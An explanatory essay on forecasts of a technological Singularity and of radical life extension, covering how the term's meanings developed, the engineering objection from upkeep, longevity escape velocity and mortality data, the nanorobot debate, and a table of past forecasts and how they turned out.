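# Forecasts of a Singularity within a lifetime, and the engineering case against them

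## What a technological Singularity is

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for present-day humans to foresee. Some transhumanists expect one within the lifetimes of people now alive. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death, and many transhumanists hope the Singularity will make this practical.

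For decades, mostly science-fiction writers, futurists and a few academics discussed the idea of a Singularity. By 2026, the heads of AI companies were applying the word to the present. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported one such claim in July. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), a lecture to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. He thinks it evident that the world is in the early stages of the Singularity. Whether either man is right depends first on what the word means, and people have used it to mean several different things.

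### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero itself. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word to technology. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversation in a 1958 tribute, quoted in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). They had discussed how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

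In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a possible cause of a Singularity. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design a better one, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, joined the two ideas and made the word famous. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical advances that it never properly absorbed. He named four ways such intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links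 between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge explained the mathematical analogy as a place where some regularity breaks down. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. Sandberg complains that critics mistake the name for a claim about infinite quantities, which hardly anyone makes, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

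Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a wide public with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He starts from growth curves, especially those for computing. His "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps build the next.

### Three meanings that people run together

To define the concept more precisely, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians list, a mailing list popular with transhumanists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the word covered at least three separate claims: a near-vertical rise in the speed of technical change (Verticality), the arrival of minds far better than ours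 (Superintelligence), and a barrier to foresight (Unpredictability). He could not tell from Vinge's writing whether all three belonged to the definition, so it was unclear whether a Singularity would have occurred if the first two came true and the third failed.

Anders Sandberg distinguished three meanings of the term: a "transcension" in which people become more than human, a prediction horizon, and an inflexion point at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The last is nearly the opposite of the popular meaning. By 2009 he had counted nine meanings in the literature. He judged that three groups of them mattered most and credited Bostrom with noticing these first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a similar division into three "schools", and the LessWrong Wiki associates each with a thinker, pairing Kurzweil with accelerating change, Good with the intelligence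 explosion, and Vinge with the event horizon.

**Ever faster change.** A claim that change is accelerating must specify what is being measured. The philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires anyone who asserts a singularity to name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. The choice of quantity matters a great deal. In a selection of posts from the 1998 debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson proposed measuring the growth of world output. He noted that this growth had barely quickened over the century, even though computer speeds had risen enormously. He also calculated that if computing power kept growing at its usual pace until it dominated the economy, the economy would then double perhaps every two years. That would be very fast by any historical standard, but he was unsure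 whether it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

**The arrival of superintelligence.** In this sense, the Singularity is the arrival of an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, an event that could in principle happen on a particular day. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would reach any human insight after living the equivalent of a thousand years as a dog.

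One definition of the Singularity is **a horizon beyond which prediction fails**. Vinge had noticed that science-fiction writers, whose trade is extrapolation, were running into what he called an opaque wall across the future. Bostrom (1997), in a mailing-list reply headed *Re: Black Goo*, objected that such a horizon depends on the observer. Anyone who made one meaningful prediction about the far side would have no Singularity, even if computing were growing explosively. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, doubted that the wall would be opaque. A butterfly's instincts treat a human as a large animal to avoid, which is a good prediction for the butterfly's purposes. So even if we understand superhuman minds as poorly as insects understand us, as people often say, we might still foresee a few things about them without being able to follow them in detail.

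Each of the three meanings can apply without the other two, as the example of medicine in an imaginary country shows. Suppose that its laboratories, using ordinary software and ever cheaper instruments, double their output of good drugs every two years. Change is accelerating, but no machine outthinks the chemists, and forecasters can predict next year's total from the trend. Suppose instead that one machine outthinks every chemist alive, but each drug still needs ten years of trials and the regulator approves as many a year as before. Superintelligence has arrived, but the pace of change is the same and the health ministry's forecasts remain fairly accurate. Or suppose that neither happens, and a civil war makes it impossible to predict which hospitals, laboratories or laws will exist in five years. Prediction has then failed for reasons unrelated to machine intelligence.

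Public discussion rarely separates these three meanings. Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот“*, a Bulgarian report whose title quotes Altman's remark that he had waited for this all his life, gives a typical definition that combines them. It describes the Singularity as the point where AI passes human intelligence and begins to advance at a pace that people find hard to predict or control. According to the same report, Altman claimed that we are now "sort of" in the Singularity. A year earlier he had suggested that AI would surpass humans in every field by 2030. If that had not yet happened by July 2026, his claim makes sense only as a statement about acceleration, and somebody who uses the word as Vinge did can reject it without disputing any facts about current AI.

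### AGI forecasts and Singularity forecasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches humans across most intellectual work. Some forecasters define it much more strictly than others, so a date for AGI means little without its definition. Vesti.bg cites a survey of 2,778 specialists who gave a 50% chance that AI will outperform humans at every task by 2047. This forecast of machine ability doesn't cover how much better than humans the machines would become, how quickly, or what would happen outside the computer.

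A person can therefore expect AGI without a Singularity. Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, took this position in his comment for Hanson's discussion. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, since humans already have that level of intelligence and have not yet worked out how to build anything smarter. He expected a "surge" instead of a Singularity.

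Vinge's core claim was more modest than its reputation suggests. In September 1998 he reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for some time, and the progress that follows would be harder to understand than any past advance. Neither point specifies when this would happen or how fast. Hanson, rather exasperated, concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and speed but did not treat them as part of the concept. Predicting a Singularity within a lifetime therefore goes well beyond the core claim, and the additional claims need their own support.

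### The forecast as a chain of premises

Put in order, the forecast has five steps.

1. Technology is accelerating. Vinge opened his essay with this, calling it the central feature of the twentieth century.
2. The acceleration will soon yield machines at the human level. Vinge drew his timing from the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he granted that writing the software might involve many false starts.
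3. Those machines will improve themselves, and each improvement will help to produce the next. AI companies now call this recursive self-improvement. NDTV's *How AI Went From Hallucianating To Threatening Humanity*, an explainer from September 2026, answers "not fully" to the question whether AI can already do it, though AI increasingly helps engineers to build better AI.
4. The results will reach the physical world quickly, as medicines, machines and factories. Finney worried in 1998 that laboratories might turn out ideas far faster than society could take them in. Hanson replied that this had always been so, and that the speed at which people absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth.
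5. All this will happen while people now alive still live. For a child born this year that could mean any time before about 2110. A reader of sixty has far less room.

The five steps together are less likely to be true than any one of them alone. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% a step, it would be 59%. These figures are only illustrative, and this calculation can understate the forecast's chances. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, so three would remain if AI research failed, and somebody who already accepts that machines can redesign themselves at great speed may find the remaining steps easy to accept. Still, a strong case for any one step, such as rapid growth in computing power, does not establish the others.

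### Upkeep, and the objection from engineering

The engineers' objection starts with degradation, the loss of a system's performance or reliability over time. On a steel road bridge, for example, salt water seeps through the joints in the deck, the girders rust and traffic cracks the surface. Upkeep, or maintenance, is the work and money that keep the bridge performing as it should. Crews clear the drains, reseal the joints and repaint the steel. This work preserves the bridge but doesn't add a second one, so a council that spent its whole budget on upkeep would end the year with only what it had at the start.

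Suppose the council skips this year's repainting of the bridge to pay for a school. The bridge opens the next morning and drivers notice no difference. The painting is now deferred maintenance, which means upkeep that was due but has been postponed, and it joins the other postponed jobs in the council's backlog. Meanwhile the bridge keeps rusting, and it may eventually need welding instead of just paint.

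A bridge can also become inadequate without rusting, if lorries grow heavier over the decades. Software cannot rust, and much of its ageing comes from changes like this in the world around it.

The engineering objection to a Singularity concerns technology as a whole. Complex systems degrade and keep working only while somebody repairs them, which the people responsible often fail to do. The more such systems a society builds, the more of its effort goes into upkeep, so progress should slow or stop before any runaway improvement. Self-improving machines would also be complex systems in need of repair.

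A similar worry appeared in the 1998 discussion. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that a simple "resistive term", by which he meant glitches and failures of power and support, will make any singularity non-singular. One of the meanings of "Singularity" that Sandberg later collected is a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection brings greater rewards and instability until a crisis arrives. Vinge took the possibility seriously too. When he asked himself how he would bet, which he called foolish, he ranked a very hard takeoff first, meaning a leap to superintelligence too sudden for people to react to. He ranked second a future in which no Singularity occurs because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.

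## The transhumanist vision, and living long enough to see it

The last premise of the forecast, that the Singularity will come within the lifetime of people now alive, matters personally to many transhumanists because they hope not to die. They expect future medicine to end ageing. Some want to merge with machines by adding electronic parts to the body and brain, and some hope for mind uploading, a proposed way to copy a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Many count on molecular nanotechnology to provide the tools, by building materials and machines with each molecule placed exactly where a designer wants it. A delay of twenty years could mean that a particular transhumanist dies before these technologies arrive.

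### From Huxley to Kurzweil

Julian Huxley, a British biologist and committed eugenicist who became the first director-general of UNESCO, gave transhumanism its name. In an essay headed "Transhumanism", Huxley (1957) argued that humans now determine the future direction of evolution on earth. He set no date for the result. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* opens with a passage in which he writes that once enough people can truly say they believe in transhumanism, the species will be on the threshold of a new kind of existence.

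Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, an Iranian diplomat's son born in Belgium in 1930, attached a date to the hope of living long enough to see the transhumanist future. He played basketball for Iran at the Olympic Games, worked for the United Nations and in the 1970s changed his name to FM-2030. According to *What happens when FM 2030 is resurrected* (2020), the number expressed his hope of living until at least 2030, when he would turn 100. He expected that by then technology would be able to keep people alive forever, as he explained in Miami New Times' *His Name Is FM-2030*. His 1989 book, *Are You a Transhuman?*, foresaw minds downloaded to computers and new bodies replacing old ones. "I am no longer my body," he wrote, as quoted in Mar's *Man of the Future*. He died in 2000, and The Believer describes in some detail how surgeons removed his head to preserve it in the hope of a later revival.

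Max More, the philosopher who expected a "surge" instead of a Singularity, turned these hopes into a set of principles. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. He contrasts it with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress* describes his thought as stressing continuous improvement over any final state of perfection. This makes More's version especially vulnerable to the engineering objection, because a society that puts all its effort into preserving what it has would make no progress in his sense.

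Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how uploading might work in his book *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain cells and writes a program that imitates them. The patient presses a button to switch between the real cells and the simulation. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec thought the patient would survive, because he considered a person to be a pattern rather than the matter that carries it. Someone who believes a person is a living body will conclude that the surgeon has slowly killed the patient and left a good imitation.

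Nobody can yet make the necessary measurements of a human brain. In 2024 an international group of researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't by itself show how each connection changes as the animal learns.

Kurzweil combines all these hopes in one timetable. He expects people to merge with machines by 2045, using brain-computer interfaces, cloud computing and tiny robots inside the body, according to Wagh (2026) in *Humans Could Live For 1,000 Years by 2050*. Transhumanists often present such a merger as a continuation of familiar medical devices. Telepolis' *From Human to Posthuman*, for instance, starts with pacemakers, artificial joints and contact lenses. But a pacemaker takes over one well-understood job. An implant that raised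 intelligence would have to improve on processes that neuroscientists can't yet fully describe, so the success of pacemakers is little evidence that it will work.

The sociologist Steve Fuller points out that life extension and uploading lead in quite different directions. In Futures Podcast's *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, he suggests that they are grouped together largely because the same people attack both. A person who wants to keep a healthy body for centuries doesn't need uploading to work. Kurzweil connects them by treating each technology as a bridge to the next. In their 2004 book *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, he and the physician Terry Grossman argued that good diet and existing medicine would keep readers alive until biotechnology arrived, and biotechnology would keep them alive until nanotechnology did.

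### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the condition in which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of years that people of a given age have left to live.

A person with 30 years of remaining life expectancy uses up one of them each year. If medicine adds 0.3 years per calendar year, the person loses a net 0.7 years annually and has 29.3 left after one year and 23 after ten. The total runs out after 30 ÷ 0.7, or about 43 years, 13 more than without the medical progress. If medicine adds a full year per calendar year, the person's remaining life expectancy stays at 30 years for as long as that pace continues.

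Now suppose that medicine adds 0.3 years annually for the next 15 years and a full year annually after that. The same person reaches the turning point with 19.5 years left, and that figure then stays constant. An older neighbour who starts with 10 years left dies after a little over 14 years, just before the turning point, which is why transhumanists care so much about when it comes.

Actual life tables differ slightly from this simple accounting. According to US Social Security Administration figures reported by the Ukrainian news site 24tv (2026), a man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average, and a man of 61 has 21.04. The difference is only 0.75 years because the average at 61 leaves out the men who died at 60. Medical progress that added about nine months of life expectancy each year would therefore keep his remaining years level.

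Escape velocity wouldn't make anybody immortal. Kurzweil concedes this in an interview reported by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026), noting that a ten-year-old may have decades ahead in theory and still die tomorrow. If medicine permanently held people's risk of dying at 1 in 200 a year, half of them would be dead within about 140 years.

Average life expectancy can also rise without old people living any longer. Imagine a country where one baby in ten dies soon after birth and everyone else lives to 75. Life expectancy at birth is 67.5 years. A vaccination campaign that saves all the babies raises it to 75, but a woman of 70 still has five years left. Much of the twentieth century's progress came from gains of this kind. In a 2016 interview with *Playboy*, Kurzweil specified that he meant remaining life expectancy, not the figure based on a person's birth date.

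Changes in life expectancy over a few years can be misleading. American life expectancy at birth had dropped to 76.4 years in 2021, which Scientific American gives as 2.4 years below 2019. By 2024 it had risen to a record 79 (Stobbe, 2026, *Life is actually getting better—and longer—for Americans*). Much of this rise was recovery from the pandemic. It averaged almost 0.9 years per year, which looks close to escape velocity, but the net gain from 2019 to 2024 was only about 0.2 years.

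### Ageing as damage that doctors could repair

Aubrey de Grey, a British scientist who studies the biology of ageing, has made the most detailed case for escape velocity. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) defines the threshold by death rates. In the age range where most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, the two changes would roughly cancel out. A man with a 2% risk of dying this year would ordinarily face 2.2% next year, but with the cut he would face 1.98%.

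De Grey argues that a first treatment extending healthy lifespan by 30% would give its beneficiaries about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop a second generation of treatments, and so on. The first treatment therefore wouldn't have to provide centuries of life itself. Those just too old to benefit fully would live perhaps 20 to 30 years longer than their parents. If the 10% annual decline continued indefinitely, he calculated, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

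De Grey regards ageing as damage that the body's normal processes leave behind, and he sorts it into seven categories. Some cells die and aren't replaced, while others stop working properly but don't die. Waste accumulates inside cells and between them. Links form between proteins and stiffen the tissue. Mutations build up in the cell nucleus, where the main danger is cancer, and in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. He proposes treatments that would periodically repair each kind of damage rather than slow the processes that cause it. This matters for somebody already old, because only slowing further damage would leave the existing damage in place.

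In talks, de Grey compares the body to a vintage car. Its makers may have expected it to last 15 years, but an owner who replaces the rusted panels and worn bearings can still drive it after 70. The owner only has to repair damage before it becomes serious, which doesn't require redesigning the engine or understanding everything about metal fatigue.

De Grey's hope therefore also depends on maintenance, which both weakens and supports the engineering objection. If doctors can keep something as complicated as a human body going indefinitely, complexity alone doesn't make decline inevitable. But the patient will depend on clinics, laboratories and drug factories forever. De Grey expects new kinds of damage to appear as people reach ages no one has reached before, and he assumes that research will stay intense enough to find remedies in time. A 15-year gap in this work, perhaps because of a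 war or a long depression, could kill a patient of 200.

### What the mortality data show

The main evidence against a rapid approach to escape velocity comes from death records. In a 2024 study in *Nature Aging*, Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and colleagues called radical life extension implausible in this century. They examined records from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with very long-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and Australia. They defined "radical life extension" as a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per calendar year. Some scientists had expected gains of that size to continue into this century, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity site Lifespan.io.

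Gains in life expectancy have shrunk. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* puts the average increase at six and a half years since 1990, or roughly 0.22 years per year over the study period. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports that the annual rise fell below 0.2 years in almost every population. The researchers also estimated that, on average across the ten populations studied, about 5% of recently born girls and 1.8% of boys will reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, the estimates were 12.8% and 4.4%.

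This is largely because saving a life adds fewer years when the person is old. Saving a baby may add 80 years, while saving a man of 88 from a heart attack adds only a few, since another disease will probably kill him soon. Olshansky, in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, estimates that a complete cure for cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years and a cure for heart disease by about 4.5. Curing all fatal diseases would raise it to about 90. The 2024 study found that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% fall in their death rates, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% fall. De Grey's threshold would require death rates to fall by about 10% every year indefinitely.

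De Grey accepts the data but objects to the title. He replied that the study provides solid evidence that lifespans will rise by more than another decade only if medicine makes fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but no evidence that such breakthroughs are implausible. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person who will live to 150 had already been born. Austad says the study doesn't affect the bet, because both men always agreed that a breakthrough would have to come first. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, adds in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that nobody was using treatments designed to slow ageing during those thirty years.

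These replies are right about what past data can prove. Olshansky's team wrote that the limits "are not brick walls for longevity", and Olshansky, who describes ageing as the wearing out of bodily parts, also considers it modifiable. But the study counts heavily against any forecast that relies on existing trends, as Kurzweil's partly does. According to 24tv, he says scientific progress already gives people back about four months for every year they live and that this figure will grow. Yet even life expectancy at birth, the easiest to raise, was recently increasing by less than two and a half months a year in the long-lived populations, and the gains were shrinking.

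### Rejuvenation in animals and people

Biologists can already change how long animals live. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay, describes how silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. Gains in mice are smaller. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported in 2025 that the drugs rapamycin and trametinib, given together, lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, takes animal results like these as evidence that the maximum human lifespan, so far 122 years, isn't fixed either.

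De Grey had set himself a harder test in 2004. The goal was to take mice of a long-lived strain that had already lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan and triple their remaining time, so that they lived about 67% longer than normal. He gave this a high probability of happening within ten years if funding reached perhaps $100 million a year. No one had produced such mice by 2014, but his own research foundation never had more than a small fraction of that money, so this is only weak evidence against his biological claims. He was more cautious about people, saying that effective therapies were at least 25 years away and might take 100.

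The first human trial of partial cellular reprogramming, a much-discussed approach to ageing, began in 2026. Every cell carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active, and their pattern changes with age. Reprogramming uses a few genes to restore a younger pattern. David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist and co-founder of the company running the trial, thinks ageing results largely from the loss of this information, "not irreversible damage", as he said when Life Biosciences (2026) announced the first patient in June. De Grey, by contrast, thinks the damage is real and doctors must clear it away. They also disagreed in 2004, when de Grey criticised Sinclair for expecting only a modest extension of human life, perhaps 30%.

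The treatment, ER-100, is a harmless virus that carries three genes and is injected into the eye. Patients then take the antibiotic doxycycline by mouth for 56 days to keep the genes switched on. The doctors plan to treat about 18 people with damage to the optic nerve. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that the eye was chosen because it is fairly self-contained, so any harm should stay local. Too much reprogramming can make a cell lose its identity and may lead to cancer, so the company left out a fourth gene associated with tumours.

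In October 2026, Life Biosciences released results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma. None had a serious adverse event, which is encouraging for a new kind of treatment. Two of the three improved on a standard visual field test, by more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points tested. But three patients are very few, everyone involved knew who was receiving the drug, and the company reported no untreated patients for comparison. Nobody measured ageing outside the eye. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks and her co-authors doubt that reprogramming could work throughout the body without serious side effects.

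Against this background, Kurzweil's dates look very early. In the 2016 *Playboy* interview he expected escape velocity around 2029. He gave the same date in March 2024, but by June 2026 he was giving 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*. Neither year has come, so neither forecast has failed, but in a little over two years his predicted date went from five years away to six. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* gives his age as 78, so he would be about 84 in 2032.

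Kurzweil expects computers to speed up slow medical trials by generating millions of possible treatments and testing them on "simulated humans" by 2030. Simulation could help researchers discard bad candidates sooner. But they would have to check the simulation against real people before relying on its predictions about lifespan, and people age slowly. Olshansky, who calls escape velocity "voodoo demography", has made the same objection, arguing that proving a treatment adds 20 years requires patients who have lived those years. Doctors might approve a drug earlier based on blood tests or other signs of biological age, but patients would then be taking it without knowing whether it would deliver the extra decades.

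### The dispute over nanorobots

Kurzweil's later bridge depends on robots small enough to work inside the body. The idea goes back to the American engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by guiding chemical reactions one at a time. Their products would include machines that enter living cells and repair them.

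Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked this proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so a machine that fully controlled a reaction would have to hold all of them at once. The space is only about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across, and the machine's fingers wouldn't fit because they would also be made of atoms. The atoms being moved would also tend to bond to the fingers, making them hard to release. Smalley called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

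Drexler replied in an open letter and then in an exchange with Smalley that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that grip separate atoms. His machines would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against a chosen spot, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. The ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells, shows that molecular machines can follow instructions and build complicated products without fingers. Smalley countered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials that engineers want. Drexler answered that his factories would operate dry, with mechanical arms moving the molecules. His design answers the objection about fingers, but the ribosome then supports his case less well, because it is soft and works in water.

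Richard Jones, a British physicist, made a different objection in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and later in an article for *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepts that molecular machines are possible, because cells are full of them. He doubts that engineers can shrink the rigid gears and bearings of ordinary machinery and use them in the body. At that scale, water is extremely viscous, surfaces stick together, and colliding molecules constantly shake every part.

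The shaking typically moves a part by about √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *s* the part's stiffness. At body temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. A part a hundred times softer wobbles by about 0.2 nanometres and can easily miss its target. Drexler made similar calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992), which is why he prefers stiff, diamond-like materials. Jones replies that stiffness does not solve other problems: the surfaces of such tiny parts may rearrange themselves, friction may produce too much heat, and proteins in the blood will stick to foreign objects.

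A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the calculations in 2006, concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and recommended experiments. Twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Medicine has had more success with designs nearer to Jones's, such as the soft fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Smalley didn't prove that Drexler's machines are impossible, but a forecast that depends on having them within twenty years assumes engineers will quickly succeed at something they have barely started.

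### Is it a religion?

Transhumanism promises an end to death and a new kind of existence, and critics soon compared it to religion. *The Spectator* ran its January 1958 review of Huxley's essays under the heading *Latter-Day Saints*. Huxley had encouraged the comparison by writing "We need a name for this new belief," a line that the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Julian Huxley on Human Potential* now quotes. Philosophy for Life describes his transhumanism as a religious creed. Other parallels include the hope of resurrecting FM-2030 from his frozen head, the separation of mind from flesh in uploading, and the Singularity's resemblance to a day of judgement after which believers live forever.

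More rejects the charge. In Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he compares transhumanism with secular humanism and Confucianism, which guide people's lives without supernatural belief. He also calls it a "eupraxsophy", the philosopher Paul Kurtz's word for a nonreligious outlook that relies on logic, observation and science. The transhumanist artist Natasha Vita-More is wary of the word "immortality" and complains in Futures Podcast's *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More* about the pseudoscience around it.

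The comparison helps explain why people want the forecast to be true, but a motive doesn't refute a claim. Many cancer researchers fear cancer, and some have watched a parent die of it, but we don't judge a new drug by its inventor's grief. Fear of death is equally irrelevant to whether reprogramming restores the optic nerve. Critics have motives too, since someone who has made peace with dying at 85 may not want to hear that it was avoidable.

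The motive still gives outsiders a reason to check the evidence more carefully, particularly when a forecaster's date falls within his own likely lifetime. It also helps to ask what would count against the belief. Mortality statistics should show by the mid-2030s whether a prediction of "escape velocity by 2032" was badly wrong, but there is no such test for the claim that technology will defeat death eventually. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, makes the belief even harder to test, because patients can stay frozen indefinitely and a believer need not lose hope if none has been revived by a given year.

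## The dates forecast, and how earlier ones turned out

A forecast that the Singularity will come "within a lifetime" can be checked only if the forecaster says whose lifetime. This could mean the forecaster's own lifetime, that of anyone alive today, or one that future medicine has greatly extended.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was then 33, as Muehlhauser notes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), and he died in 2016. If he meant his own lifetime, this did not happen. If he meant the lifetime of anyone then living, a baby born that year could still be alive in the 2070s. Under the same generous reading, a forecast made today would run until about 2110, or until 2148 if a child born this year matches the record lifespan of 122 years.

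The third reading may set no deadline. A 60-year-old man who can expect to live another 22 years would ordinarily have a deadline of 2048, but if medicine reaches longevity escape velocity, that deadline moves back by a year every year. Many transhumanists expect advanced machines to provide this medicine, so they are partly relying on the Singularity to keep them alive long enough to see it. The forecast would still fail if everyone now alive died first, but nobody could establish that for more than a century.

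Even a forecast with a date can be imprecise. Gander, in *When Twilight Becomes Sunrise*, a 2026 newsletter, repeats Kurzweil's claim that medicine will overcome death from old age by 2032, then adds that 2033 or 2034 would do equally well. A year or two of tolerance is reasonable, but a forecaster who allows it should also give a date after which the forecast counts as wrong.

### The main forecasts

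In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
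|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | Technological progress will resemble "a straight line to infinity" | 2025 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" "within the twentieth century" | 2000 | Failed |
| FM-2030 | 1970s onwards | Technology will be able to keep people alive forever | 2030 | Open, but he died in 2000 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputers will match the brain's computing power; robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years | 2010; 2038 | Hardware arrived early by his estimate; robots open |
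| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | "Within thirty years", the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023; outer bound 2030 | First date missed; outer bound open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | 2029 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001 | AI will pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2020 | Failed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

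The American historian Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he turned it into a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended the law to human thought.

Good made several forecasts besides the one in the table. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that such machines would cause an explosion in science in 1978, and put the cost at roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

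Vinge changed his mind less, and in comments added to his essay in 2003 he still considered the range from 2005 to 2030 reasonable. The thirty years he gave in the essay's opening sentence ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, but 2030 is still four years away. If Altman and Clark are right that the Singularity has begun, it began within Vinge's range.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about ten trillion operations a second, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Virginia Tech built one in 2003 from 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million. By his measure the hardware arrived seven years early, but nobody knew what program would make it think. He may also have set the requirement too low. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware equal to the brain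 was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could have been too weak by a factor of ten billion.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is when he expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He treats a pass as the arrival of AGI. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each contestant. Shorter tests are much easier to pass. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. This is good evidence that machines can imitate people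 in casual conversation, but it doesn't settle the bet.

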